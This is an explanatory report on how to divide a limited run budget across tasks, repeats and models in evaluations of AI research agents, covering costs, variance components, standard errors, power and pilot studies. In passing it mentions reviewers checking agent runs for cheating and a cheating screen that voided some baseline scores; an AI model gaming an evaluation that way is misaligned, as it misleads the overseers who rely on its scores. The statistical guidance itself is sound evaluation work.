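# Allocating a limited run budget across tasks, repeats and models in AI research evaluations

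## What a run costs and why few runs leave a score uncertain

Evaluations of AI research ability measure how well AI agents carry out machine learning research with little or no human help. An evaluator gives an agent a problem, such as training a small language model further to improve its mathematics, leaves it to work on a graphics processor (GPU) for some hours, and scores the result. Developers and safety researchers want these measurements because agents that do such work well could speed up AI development. But each attempt is expensive because the agent trains models along the way, and an evaluator may be able to pay for only a few dozen. Deciding how to divide them between more problems, more attempts at each problem and more models is therefore a statistical question as well as a financial one.

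A task is one research problem that an evaluator gives an agent, with its environment and scoring rule. A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task, and a repeat is a further independent run of the same agent on the same task. R is the number of runs per task, so R = 1 means no repeats. Many papers write "seed" for a repeat, and some write "rollout" for a run. Others use "run" for a pass through the whole benchmark, but "sweep" is clearer.

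An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a control loop. A score describes the whole system of model, scaffold and settings. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents handle post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% inside OpenAI's own scaffold and 7.7% inside an open-source one. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 75 competitions from the data-science site Kaggle. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of them with one scaffold and in 0.8% with another.

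### The bill

One part of the bill for an evaluation grows with every run, and the other grows only with the number of tasks:

total cost = (tasks × runs per task × models × cost per run) + (tasks × cost of building and baselining one task)

Baselining means finding out how people or existing methods perform on the task, so that a score has something to stand against.

PostTrainBench shows how the first part adds up. Each run lasts up to 10 hours on one H100, a data-center GPU that rents for $2.50 to $3 an hour, so its GPU time costs up to about $30. Four base models and seven target benchmarks make 28 tasks, so a sweep of all of them costs up to about $840 in GPU time. Fees for calls to the agent's own model are extra. Rank and colleagues put them at $600 to $750 for Claude Opus 4.6, about $910 for Qwen3 Max and under $35 for several others. They list these fees "per run", but the amounts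 only make sense for a whole sweep, because the one run whose log they print, in which Claude Opus 4.5 worked for more than nine hours, cost $4.62, while the listed figure for that model is about $420. A sweep with Opus 4.6 therefore costs roughly $1,500 if every run lasts the full 10 hours, but many agents stopped early, some of them typically after two or three hours.

An MLE-bench run lasts up to 24 hours on one A10, a smaller GPU, and a single sweep takes 1,800 GPU-hours. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) prices a sweep with o1-preview at about $5,500, roughly half of it for GPU rental. Chan and colleagues ran three sweeps for most systems and 36 for GPT-4o with the best scaffold, which comes to 64,800 GPU-hours at the full time limit. The maintainers of the *MLE-bench* repository still recommend at least three sweeps because agents "can be quite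 high-variance".

Runs that involve no training cost far less. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) paid about $40,000, or less than $2 per rollout, for 21,730 rollouts of 9 models on 9 benchmarks, mostly of coding, web navigation and similar work. They still left out one pairing of model and benchmark, which they expected to cost about $20,000. According to Hugging Face, the $40,000 bought only one run per task, and eight runs per task would have cost about $320,000.

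A run's cost includes grading and staff time as well as GPU time and the agent's model fees. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, tested agents on PaperBench, whose 20 tasks each require an agent to replicate a published paper. A language model grades the replications, and grading one sweep cost about $832, or $42 a paper. Leaving GPU time aside, grading cost more than running their own agent, which cost $12 to $16 a paper. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the evaluation organization METR, describes launching six runs per task, about 1,000 in all, for each model. These could theoretically finish in about a day, but the process takes at least one to two weeks because infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

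The second part of the cost, preparing tasks, is harder to estimate but can be large. To build *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) filtered 1,387 conference papers to 90 by machine and chose five by hand. They then removed each paper's method from its code, confirmed that restoring it reproduced the original results, and checked that no hint of the solution remained. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of its tasks, and uses their completion times to measure difficulty. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that, before they built common software for the job, connecting an existing benchmark to an evaluation setup could take a person-week. All of this work is needed again for a new task, but not for a repeat run of an existing one.

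The cost of a run varies widely, even among evaluations that involve training. *1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) kept runs to between 40 and 120 minutes on one A100 GPU, so all 245 runs across seven agents fit within about 245 GPU-hours. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave a team of four agents 32 GPUs for 104 hours to post-train one model. That campaign used over 3,300 GPU-hours and cost about $12,000.

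Some evaluators run a large benchmark only once. In *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages*, Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026) compared their system PRAXIST with a Claude Code baseline on all 75 MLE-bench competitions, with one sweep per system. The baseline's sweep alone cost $38,370 in model fees, which partly explains why they didn't repeat it.

| Evaluation | Tasks | Time limit and hardware per run | Runs per task | Runs per system |
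|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kampa and colleagues | 7 | 40–120 minutes, one A100 | 5 | 35 |
| Rank and colleagues | 28 | 10 hours, one H100 | 3 for leading agents, otherwise 1 | 84 or 28 |
| Garikaparthi and colleagues | 5 | 12–24 hours, one GPU | 3 | 15 |
| Chan and colleagues | 75 | 24 hours, one A10 | usually 3 | 225 |
| METR | over 100 | varies | 6 | about 1,000 |
| Li and colleagues | 75 | 24 hours (36 for five tasks), H100s | 1 | 75 |

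### Two elements of chance

Chance affects a score in two ways. The first is the choice of tasks, because a different set of equally reasonable tasks would have given a different average. The second is variation between runs of the same task. An agent may find a good idea early in one run and spend the next one stuck on a bug.

The ResearchGym results show the second element. An agent with GPT-5 beat the supplied baselines in 1 of 15 runs, and in that run it also beat the published method. In its two other runs at the same task, it fell short of the baselines. An evaluator who ran each task once would probably have concluded that the agent could not beat the baselines at all, but might by chance have concluded that it could beat the published method.

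METR reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent with GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. Most of the variation is between tasks. The split is probably a little less sharp than it looks, because with six runs, an agent with a true success rate of 0.9 on a task will still succeed all six times about half the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53).

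Between-task variance, written σ_b², measures how much the true success rates differ from task to task. Run variance, written μ_w, measures how much outcomes differ between repeats of the same task, averaged over tasks. Published error bars often cover only run variance. *ScienceFlow* (2026), from a team at Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, reports three sweeps of MLE-bench that won 54, 53 and 51 medals, and summarizes them as 70.22 ± 1.18%. All three sweeps used the same 75 competitions, so the ± doesn't account for the choice of competitions. The standard deviation of the medal rate between sweeps was about 2 percentage points. If the 75 competitions were a random draw from a larger pool, the standard deviation for a single sweep would be about 5 points. The 2-point figure is relevant to claims about these competitions, and the 5-point figure to claims about tasks of this kind.

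### How uncertain a score is

The running example in this report is an invented agent that succeeds in 40% of its runs, averaged over a wide population of tasks. Its between-task variance is 0.10 and its run variance is 0.14. Each run takes 10 H100-hours, as in PostTrainBench, so 60 runs take 600 H100-hours, or 25 days on one GPU. At the rental prices above, 60 runs cost $1,500 to $1,800, excluding model fees.

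Variance is the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean. If a success counts as 1, a failure counts as 0 and the mean success rate is 0.40, one run on a randomly chosen task has variance 0.40 × 0.60² + 0.60 × 0.40² = 0.24. Part of this is run variance, which is p(1 − p) for a task with success rate p. Run variance is 0.25 for a task the agent solves half the time and zero for a task it always or never solves, and it averages 0.14 over all tasks. The remaining 0.10 is the variance of the success rates across tasks.

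The standard error is how far a measured score typically falls from the true value across repeated evaluations. For an average of n independent outcomes, it is √(variance/n). If the agent attempts 60 randomly chosen tasks once each, the standard error is √(0.24/60) ≈ 0.063. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, and intervals built this way contain the true value in 95% of evaluations. For a measured score of 0.40, the interval runs from about 0.28 to 0.52, so after 25 GPU-days the evaluator cannot tell whether the agent succeeds on just over a quarter of such tasks or about half.

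Smaller evaluations leave the score more uncertain. *EurekAgent* (2026) reports a medal rate of 85.71%, or six medals out of seven, for an agent that attempted seven MLE-bench competitions once each. If the competitions are treated as random draws, an exact 95% interval for that rate runs from 42% to more than 99%.

Three repeats give a poor estimate of run variance. The *MLE-bench* leaderboard lists Disarray at 90.91 ± 0.00% on the benchmark's 22 easiest competitions. A standard error of zero can arise when every sweep wins the same number of medals, but it does not show that the next sweep would do so. For three sweeps, the usual small-sample correction widens the 95% confidence interval by replacing the multiplier 1.96 with 4.30, taken from the t-distribution. In PostTrainBench, Claude Opus 4.6 leads with 23.2% and a standard deviation of 1.8 points across three sweeps. Its standard error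 is 1.8/√3 ≈ 1.04, and the corrected interval runs from 18.7% to 27.7%. The average scores of the next four systems all lie inside that interval, so the order of the top five should carry little weight. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited their ability to quantify variance in the benchmark.

A single sweep gives no direct estimate of run variance. PRAXIST won 60 medals to the baseline's 55. If both systems varied from sweep to sweep as much as ScienceFlow did, by about 1.5 medals, a margin of five would be slightly larger than chance usually produces. But that spread was measured on another system, over only three sweeps. The margin also equals the number of competitions counted as failures for the baseline because it had no accepted score after a screen for cheating. Where both systems had scores, the baseline did better on 36 competitions and PRAXIST on 33. Li and colleagues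 say that their medal rates are not averages over repeated sweeps. Their cost result is much more reliable. PRAXIST spent $3,054 on model fees, a twelfth of what the baseline spent, and chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

A comparison like this one can declare a difference between equal systems, which is a false positive, or miss a real difference. The usual 95% standard allows false positives in 5% of comparisons between equal systems. Power is the probability of detecting a real difference. Suppose that one agent has a true success rate of 0.40 and a second has 0.50, and that each attempts its own 60 randomly chosen tasks once. The standard error of the difference is about 0.09, so the evaluator can declare a winner only if the measured gap exceeds about 0.18. The power is then about 20%, which means that about four in five such evaluations would miss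 the improvement. Raising the power to the customary 80% would take about 385 runs per agent, or 160 GPU-days each, though testing both agents on the same tasks can reduce that number. Low power also means that the evaluations that do find the better agent exaggerate its advantage. They must measure a gap above 0.18 to detect it, which overstates the true gap of 0.10 by more than three-quarters.

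## Deciding what the runs must establish

The 600 H100-hours in the running example are enough for 60 runs. The evaluator could run 60 tasks once each, 20 tasks three times each, or 10 tasks six times each. The best choice depends on the target quantity, which is the exact number or ordering the evaluator wants to establish. This might be the agent's mean success rate on the benchmark's tasks, its mean on new tasks, the difference between two models, whether the agent clears a threshold, or whether it can ever do one particular task.

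### One score, two standard errors

A fixed-benchmark claim is about expected performance on exactly the tasks in the benchmark, so if the evaluator repeated the evaluation, only the runs would differ. A new-task claim is about performance on a wider population of tasks, of which the evaluator treats the benchmark as a sample, so repeating the evaluation would mean drawing new tasks as well. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, calls the two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. The same measured score may be the best estimate of both, but the standard errors differ.

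Suppose the agent attempts N tasks R times each, and its score is the average result. If its true success rate on task i is p_i, the average of R independent runs on that task has variance p_i(1 − p_i)/R. To get the variance of the average over all N tasks, add up these N variances and divide by N². Since p_i(1 − p_i) averages μ_w, the sum is Nμ_w/R, and therefore

fixed-benchmark variance = μ_w / (NR)

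For a new-task claim, the choice of tasks also matters. The average true success rate of N tasks drawn independently from the population has variance σ_b²/N. This adds to the variance from the runs:

new-task variance = σ_b²/N + μ_w/(NR) = (σ_b² + μ_w/R) / N

Repeats shrink only the μ_w term. With μ_w = 0.14 and σ_b² = 0.10, the three ways of spending 60 runs give these standard errors:

| Design (tasks × runs per task) | Fixed-benchmark claim | New-task claim |
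|---|---|---|
| 60 × 1 | √(0.14/60) ≈ 0.048 | √(0.24/60) ≈ 0.063 |
| 20 × 3 | √(0.14/60) ≈ 0.048 | √(0.147/20) ≈ 0.086 |
| 10 × 6 | √(0.14/60) ≈ 0.048 | √(0.123/10) ≈ 0.111 |

For a new-task claim, running 60 tasks once each is clearly the best of the three designs. For a fixed-benchmark claim the designs tie, but only because each row describes a different benchmark, of 60, 20 or 10 tasks. If the benchmark has 60 tasks and the evaluator runs a random 20 of them three times each, skipping the other 40 adds back some of the between-task variance, and the standard error for the full benchmark is about 0.075.

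For a fixed-benchmark claim, repeats also give the evaluator a direct estimate of run variance. Without it, the evaluator cannot show that the standard error is 0.048 rather than 0.063. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that, with one run per task, an interval that is valid whatever the outcomes must sometimes stay wide even when the score is exactly right.

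Many evaluators treat all 60 outcomes as independent, which gives a standard error of 0.063 for every design. For ten tasks with six runs each, that is too small for a claim about new tasks and too large for a claim about the fixed benchmark. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this mistake in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems with each of two prompts. For the typical model, treating all runs as independent gave an interval about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set.

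### Differences, thresholds and single tasks

To compare two models, the evaluator has to divide the budget between them. If each model gets 30 of the 60 runs and both attempt the same tasks, the standard error of the difference for a fixed-benchmark claim is √(0.14/30 + 0.14/30) ≈ 0.097, twice that of a single model's score from 60 runs. For a new-task claim, σ_b² is replaced by the variance, across tasks, of the gap between the two models' success rates. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes this variance as Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2Cov(x_A, x_B), where x_A and x_B are the models' true success rates on a task. It is zero if one model leads by the same margin on every task, however much the tasks differ in difficulty. When the models are good at different tasks, the variance is large and the evaluator needs more tasks. As NIST points out, two models can therefore differ clearly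 on a benchmark without differing clearly on the population of tasks it represents. The evaluator must also say whether the comparison is between models or whole systems, because a benchmark that ranks systems reliably may rank the underlying models poorly.

Cheng and colleagues describe an evaluator who advances a model to the next stage only if its success rate exceeds a threshold. An interval wholly above the threshold supports advancing the model, and an interval that crosses it leaves the decision open. Suppose the threshold is 0.30 and the example agent scores 0.40 on 60 tasks, run once each. With the variances known, the 95% interval for those 60 tasks is 0.31 to 0.49, so the agent clears the threshold on them. The interval for new tasks, calculated from the same runs, is 0.28 to 0.52, so it remains unclear whether the agent would clear the threshold on new tasks. The number of runs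 needed also depends on how far the agent's success rate is from the threshold. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would clear 0.30 after far fewer runs, so an evaluator who needs only the decision could stop with a rough score.

Finding out whether an agent can ever do one particular task calls for a different allocation, with every run going to that task until the first genuine success. If the true success rate is 0.40, six runs produce at least one success about 95% of the time (1 − 0.6⁶). However, no number of failures can show that the agent will never succeed. After 60 failures in 60 runs, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049, and an agent with that rate would be almost certain to succeed at least once in 100 further attempts. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026)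 shows that the data likewise support only a lower bound on the share of a benchmark's tasks that an agent can ever solve, because any task it has never solved may still have a small positive success rate. An evaluator looking for a dangerous ability can therefore show that it is present, but failures only put an upper limit on how often it would appear.

### Whether benchmark tasks are a random sample

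The new-task formula assumes that the tasks are independent random draws from a population, but benchmark builders rarely choose them that way. Garikaparthi and colleagues, for instance, picked the five ResearchGym papers by hand. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks and, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), found that 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means taking whatever items are easy to get. Researchers disagree about whether a new-task standard error is meaningful when tasks are not drawn at random.

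Miller argues for treating the questions as draws from an infinite, unseen population, because evaluators want to study the skill behind the questions. Psychologists had the same argument decades earlier. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, imagine a brain-imaging study in which a region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". The researchers would want to draw a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general, but an analysis that ignores differences between individual words supports a conclusion only about those six. When Westfall and colleagues reanalyzed real imaging data and allowed for such differences, they found that the standard method had inflated the test statistics by 50% to 200% in most of the datasets. Few readers of an AI research benchmark care about its particular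 tasks either, so reporting a general conclusion with an error bar that treats the tasks as fixed makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

Berk and Freedman (2001), in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, argue against assuming that conveniently available data are a random sample. They were writing about criminology, where researchers often apply standard formulas to whatever records they can obtain. Calling such records a random sample from some population is a factual claim about how they came to exist, and wanting to generalize does not make it true. Defining the population as whatever the data could have come from at random makes the reasoning circular. In their words, "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary." They suggest that a researcher can instead treat the data as the whole population and give up generalizing. For agents, this means making a fixed-benchmark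 claim, which still needs an error bar because runs vary. Unlike sampling from an imaginary population, the randomness between runs is real, since the evaluator can produce more of them.

Tasks can fail to be independent even when they are drawn from a real population. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) tested intervals that assume independent draws on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates. The intervals contained the correct value 99% of the time when the problems came from many sources, but only 54% of the time when they came from few, because the true spread tripled while the intervals stayed the same width. PostTrainBench may have a similar problem, since its 28 tasks share only seven target benchmarks. If an agent's success rate depended only on the target benchmark, the 28 tasks would provide only as much between-task information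 as seven, and the between-task part of the standard error would be twice what the formula gives.

A standard error also does not account for bias. If benchmark builders prefer tasks that a program can score, adding more such tasks makes the estimate for scorable tasks more precise but provides little information about the rest of research. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) goes further and argues that no dataset can represent general ability, because people design every dataset for some purpose and within limits.

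Ye chooses the target according to how the result will be used. The fixed set is the right target when someone reports performance on a published benchmark, compares two models on the same problems or audits a fixed bank of items. In these cases, including between-task variance in the standard error can be badly misleading. If an agent always solves half of 60 tasks and never solves the other half, it scores exactly 0.50 every time, yet the new-task formula gives a standard error of 0.065. The wider population is the right target when the problems represent a kind of work.

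Berk and Freedman's objection is hard to answer for a claim about AI research in general, but it has less force for a claim about a narrower population. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, treat tasks as draws from the process by which a benchmark's builders construct and grade them. They say that this limits their conclusions to similar tasks and does not show that the benchmark represents all real-world uses. Where a list of candidate tasks exists, the evaluator can make the assumption of random sampling true by drawing tasks from the list at random. Drawing five papers at random from the 90 on the ResearchGym shortlist would have supported a claim about those 90, although a very uncertain one.

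An evaluator who cannot decide between the two claims should report the standard error for each and label them. For 20 tasks with three runs each, the report could read: "0.40, with a standard error of 0.048 for these 20 tasks and 0.086 for new tasks of the same kind." The evaluator should also explain how the builders chose the tasks, state how many separate sources the tasks come from, and give the result of every run so that readers can recompute the errors. Zhou and colleagues report both readings for their programming problems, which were the newest available rather than a random draw. If there is room for only one error bar, the one for new tasks is safer. Ye shows that several kinds of interval designed for randomly drawn tasks remain valid for the fixed set, though wider than necessary, whereas a fixed-benchmark interval is generally too narrow for new tasks.

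### What to write down before the first run

In the threshold example, an evaluator who chose between the two claims after seeing the score could also choose the verdict. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, argue that a result supports a claim only if the claim, the way the researchers collected and analyzed the data, and the guarantee of the statistical method all match. To secure that match, the evaluator should write down four things before the first run:

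1. The target quantity. This includes the model, scaffold, time limit and scoring rule, and whether the tasks are themselves the target or a sample from something else. *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (2026) recommends naming the process that generates the problems instead of treating a benchmark's list as a population.
2. The smallest difference that matters. This should come from the decision at stake. It has a large effect on cost, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs. With separate tasks for each agent, detecting a gap of 0.10 took about 385 runs per agent, but a gap of 0.20 would take about 95 and a gap of 0.05 about 1,530. An evaluator who hopes to show that two models perform about equally needs this number too, since failing to find a difference does not show that there is none.
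3. The tolerated error. The evaluator sets one limit for false positives and another for missed differences, and says when anyone will look at interim results. The customary limits of 5% and 20% treat a false positive as the worse mistake. In a safety evaluation, missing a dangerous ability may be worse.
4. The maximum spend. This covers GPU time, model fees and grading, with a reserve for runs that crash.

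The four statements may be incompatible, and a short calculation can show this before any money is spent. Suppose the evaluator wants an 80% chance of showing that an agent with a true success rate of 0.40 clears a threshold of 0.30, with the usual 95% interval. The standard error must then be at most 0.10/2.8 ≈ 0.036, where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the interval and 0.84 for the 80% chance. A claim about the fixed benchmark needs about 110 runs (1,100 H100-hours), and a claim about new tasks needs about 190 tasks run once each (1,900 H100-hours). A budget of 600 hours allows only 60 runs, which reduces the chance of showing this to about 54% for the fixed benchmark and 35% for new tasks. The evaluator must find more money, accept a higher risk of error or settle for detecting a larger gap. With 60 runs, that gap is about 0.14 for the fixed benchmark and 0.18 for new tasks.

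## Running a pilot to learn where the variation lies

The standard errors in the running example depend on a run variance of 0.14 and a between-task variance of 0.10. An evaluator with a new agent or a new set of tasks does not know either number and cannot estimate them separately from one run per task, because a single success looks the same whether the agent always solves the task or was lucky once. The usual solution is a pilot, a small first batch in which the agent attempts a sample of tasks two or three times each.

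### Estimating the two variances

The evaluator should draw the pilot tasks at random from those planned for the main evaluation, because a pilot on the cheapest or easiest tasks would give wrong estimates of both variances. The model, scaffold and time limit should also match the main evaluation. The runs must be independent. If a provider returns a cached response, or an agent finds files from an earlier attempt, repeats will agree more often than they should.

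Before calculating anything, the evaluator needs to separate the agent's failures from failures in the test setup. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) excludes runs that failed because credit ran out or the sandbox stopped working. Counting these runs as failed attempts would make the agent look less consistent than it is.

Suppose the pilot has N tasks with R runs each, and p̂_i is the share of runs that succeed on task i. The run variance comes from disagreement within tasks:

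μ̂_w = (1/N) × Σ [R/(R − 1)] × p̂_i(1 − p̂_i)

The factor R/(R − 1) corrects for the small number of runs. On a task with a true success rate of 0.5, two runs agree half the time. The product p̂_i(1 − p̂_i) is 0 when they agree and 0.25 when they differ, so it averages 0.125. With R = 2, the factor doubles this to 0.25, the true variance. For graded scores, the sample variance of each task's runs replaces the whole term.

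The between-task variance comes from the spread of the task averages. With s² as the sample variance of the p̂_i, calculated with N − 1 in the denominator,

σ̂_b² = s² − μ̂_w/R

The subtraction is necessary because the task averages would differ by chance even if every task had the same true success rate. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is σ̂_b²/(σ̂_b² + μ̂_w). It is 1 if repeats always agree and tasks differ, and 0 if all the variation is between repeats of the same task. In the running example it is 0.10/0.24 ≈ 0.42.

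In a pilot of six tasks with two runs each, an agent might succeed 2, 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0 times. The runs disagree only on the two half-solved tasks, which each have a within-task variance of 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. Averaging over all six tasks gives μ̂_w = 1/6 ≈ 0.167. The task averages are 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, with a sample variance of 0.200. Subtracting 0.167/2 leaves σ̂_b² ≈ 0.117, so the ICC is 0.117/0.283 ≈ 0.41.

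These formulas need the result of every run on every task. Some evaluators instead estimate run variance from how much the total score changes between sweeps, which is much less precise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, simulated 100 questions with five runs each, where every outcome was a coin flip. The estimate based on sweep totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate based on individual questions. Sweep totals typically missed the true run variance by about 70%, compared with about 3% for individual questions.

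### How far to trust a small pilot

Suppose one failure on a half-solved task in the six-task pilot had been a success. The success counts would be 2, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0. The estimated run variance would halve to 0.083, the estimated between-task variance would rise to 0.200, and the ICC would rise from 0.41 to 0.71. Changing one of the twelve outcomes would therefore change the conclusion from most of the variance being between runs to most of it being between tasks.

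With two runs per task, μ̂_w is half the share of tasks with mixed results (one success and one failure), so in a small pilot it depends on very few tasks. In the running example, each task has a 28% chance of mixed results. About 13% of six-task pilots would show differences between tasks but no mixed results, giving an estimated ICC of 1. Another 21% would give an estimated between-task variance of zero or below. So about a third of these pilots would give an extreme or meaningless ICC, although the true value is 0.42.

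Adding tasks to a pilot usually helps more than adding runs. Zhou and colleagues estimated each model's ICC from a random half of their programming problems and compared it with the value from the other half. With two or three runs per problem, the estimate was off by 0.09 to 0.11 on average. Using all five runs on both halves reduced the error only to 0.08, because most of it came from the choice of problems. But each half had about 50 problems, far more than most research evaluations can run repeatedly.

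In the running example, the standard error of μ̂_w from two runs per task is about 0.09 with six tasks, 0.07 with ten and 0.05 with twenty. Running twenty tasks twice would use 400 of the 600 H100-hours. The evaluator therefore cannot measure the variances precisely before spending most of the budget, and should use the pilot to rule out extreme values. To check whether the remaining uncertainty matters, the evaluator can plan the main evaluation twice, assuming a low ICC such as 0.2 and then a high one such as 0.7. If the two plans are similar, further piloting has little value.

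A negative σ̂_b² means that the task averages differ by less than run variance alone would produce on average. For example, counts of 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0 give σ̂_b² ≈ −0.067. A true variance cannot be negative, so evaluators usually replace the estimate with zero. This is reasonable when a calculation needs a variance, but it does not show that the tasks are equally hard. The evaluator should also report the original value, because anyone who averages estimates from many pilots after replacing the negative ones with zero will overestimate the between-task variance.

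A hierarchical model avoids impossible estimates. It treats the tasks' success rates as draws from one common distribution, estimated from all the tasks together. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) uses a beta distribution, a flexible distribution over values between 0 and 1, with mean ξ and dispersion δ. The between-task variance is then ξ(1 − ξ)δ and the run variance is ξ(1 − ξ)(1 − δ), so δ is the ICC and always lies between 0 and 1. However, the evaluator must choose a prior, which states how plausible each value of ξ and δ is before the pilot. The table shows the results of applying this model to the three six-task pilots, with a prior that treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally plausible.

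| Successes in two runs | μ̂_w | σ̂_b² | ICC from the formulas | Mean ICC from the hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.167 | 0.117 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| 2, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0 | 0.083 | 0.200 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.333 | −0.067 | −0.25 | 0.21 |

Changing one outcome now moves the ICC by 0.16 instead of 0.30. The pilot has still established little, because the first estimate of 0.39 has a standard deviation of 0.22. A prior based on earlier evaluations can reduce this uncertainty if those evaluations really are similar. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses prior information in a related model to stabilize the results of tasks with few questions.

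### What evaluators have measured

The measurements by Zhou and colleagues are among the most detailed for coding. They used problems from the practice site LeetCode, whose official judge determined whether each program passed. The models wrote a single answer per run, without tools, at a temperature of 0.3, a fairly low setting for how randomly a model picks its next word. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. The ICC ranged from 0.59 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.95 for Qwen-Turbo, with a median of 0.74. These figures exclude two models whose settings were inconsistent or outside the researchers' control. A shorter prompt raised the median only slightly, to 0.77.

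If an evaluator treats all runs as independent, the interval for a new-task claim is too narrow by a factor of √(1 + (R − 1) × ICC). With five runs per task (R = 5) and an ICC of 0.74, the factor is 1.99, which matches the roughly twofold error that Zhou and colleagues measured. The error grows with the number of repeats. In an example with 20 tasks and 20 runs each, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) reports a standard error of 0.073 when it accounts for runs being grouped by task and 0.025 when it does not.

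Agents that use tools vary more widely. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues ran most of their agents 64 times per question on GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use at three levels of difficulty, and FRAMES, which requires finding and combining facts from several documents. The ICC ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 across the GAIA levels and from 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES. On the hardest GAIA level, GPT-4o had an ICC of 0.30 and GPT-5 had 0.63, which the team interprets as an improvement in consistency. But their figures imply that GPT-5's run variance was about 0.094, roughly twice GPT-4o's 0.044. GPT-4o's ICC was low mainly because it failed nearly every question, so its results varied little between questions. An evaluator should therefore report the between-question variance and the run variance as well as the ICC.

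Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend 8 to 16 runs per question for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning, because their ICC estimates kept falling as they added runs. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA level, the estimate fell from 0.43 with two runs to 0.30 with 64. But their formula for between-task variance does not subtract μ̂_w/R, and the missing term is large enough to explain the fall. If the formula subtracts it, a pilot can use two or three runs per task and cover more tasks with the remaining runs.

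Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems for agents to fix. They tested three models in two scaffolds at two temperatures, with ten sweeps of each combination. The standard deviation between sweeps was 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. They report no ICC, but multiplying the number of tasks by the variance between sweeps gives a rough estimate of μ_w. For Devstral-2 in a minimal scaffold, which solved 63.5% of the problems, μ_w is 500 × 0.011² ≈ 0.06 and the ICC is about 0.7. For DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold, which solved 34.4%, μ_w is about 0.11 and the ICC about 0.5. With only ten sweeps, each estimate of μ_w could easily be wrong by half.

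Several other evaluations report how many tasks had mixed results, which lets a reader estimate the ICC. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks. *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro three times on each of 107 operations-research tasks, such as scheduling and planning. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 computer-use tasks. It solved 42 of them every time and six never. The share for METR's tasks near GPT-5's limit is about a third, close to the share in *ORAgentBench*.

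| Evaluation | Runs per task | Tasks with mixed results | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 5 | 20% | 0.59–0.95 |
| Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 | 10 | 27% within five runs | about 0.7 |
| Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview | 10 | 37% within five runs | about 0.5 |
| *Contain, Conform, Compare* | 8 | 27% | 0.66 |
| *ORAgentBench* | 3 | 31% | 0.43–0.54 |
| METR, GPT-5 on 90-minute to 3-hour tasks | 6 | about 33% | 0.60–0.78 |
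| *cua-speedrun* | 5 | 4% | 0.93 |

The METR range is based on an assumed success rate of about half, because these tasks are near the length at which GPT-5 succeeds about half the time. Run variance is larger when many tasks are near the agent's limit. *AgentLens* (2026) chose a mid-range model, GLM-5.1, to expose this variation, and 16 of its 32 scenarios gave mixed results over five runs. The same benchmark can therefore have a very different ICC for next year's model.

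A published ICC may compare configurations rather than tasks. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent four scientific tasks, such as estimating how far galaxies' light has shifted toward red. They varied the model, the time limit, the information in the prompt and two other settings to make 432 configurations, and ran each one five times on every task. Their ICC is the share of score variance that lies between configurations on the same task. Pooled over three of the tasks, it was 39% across all completed runs and 46% after they excluded runs that scored too low to count as genuine attempts.

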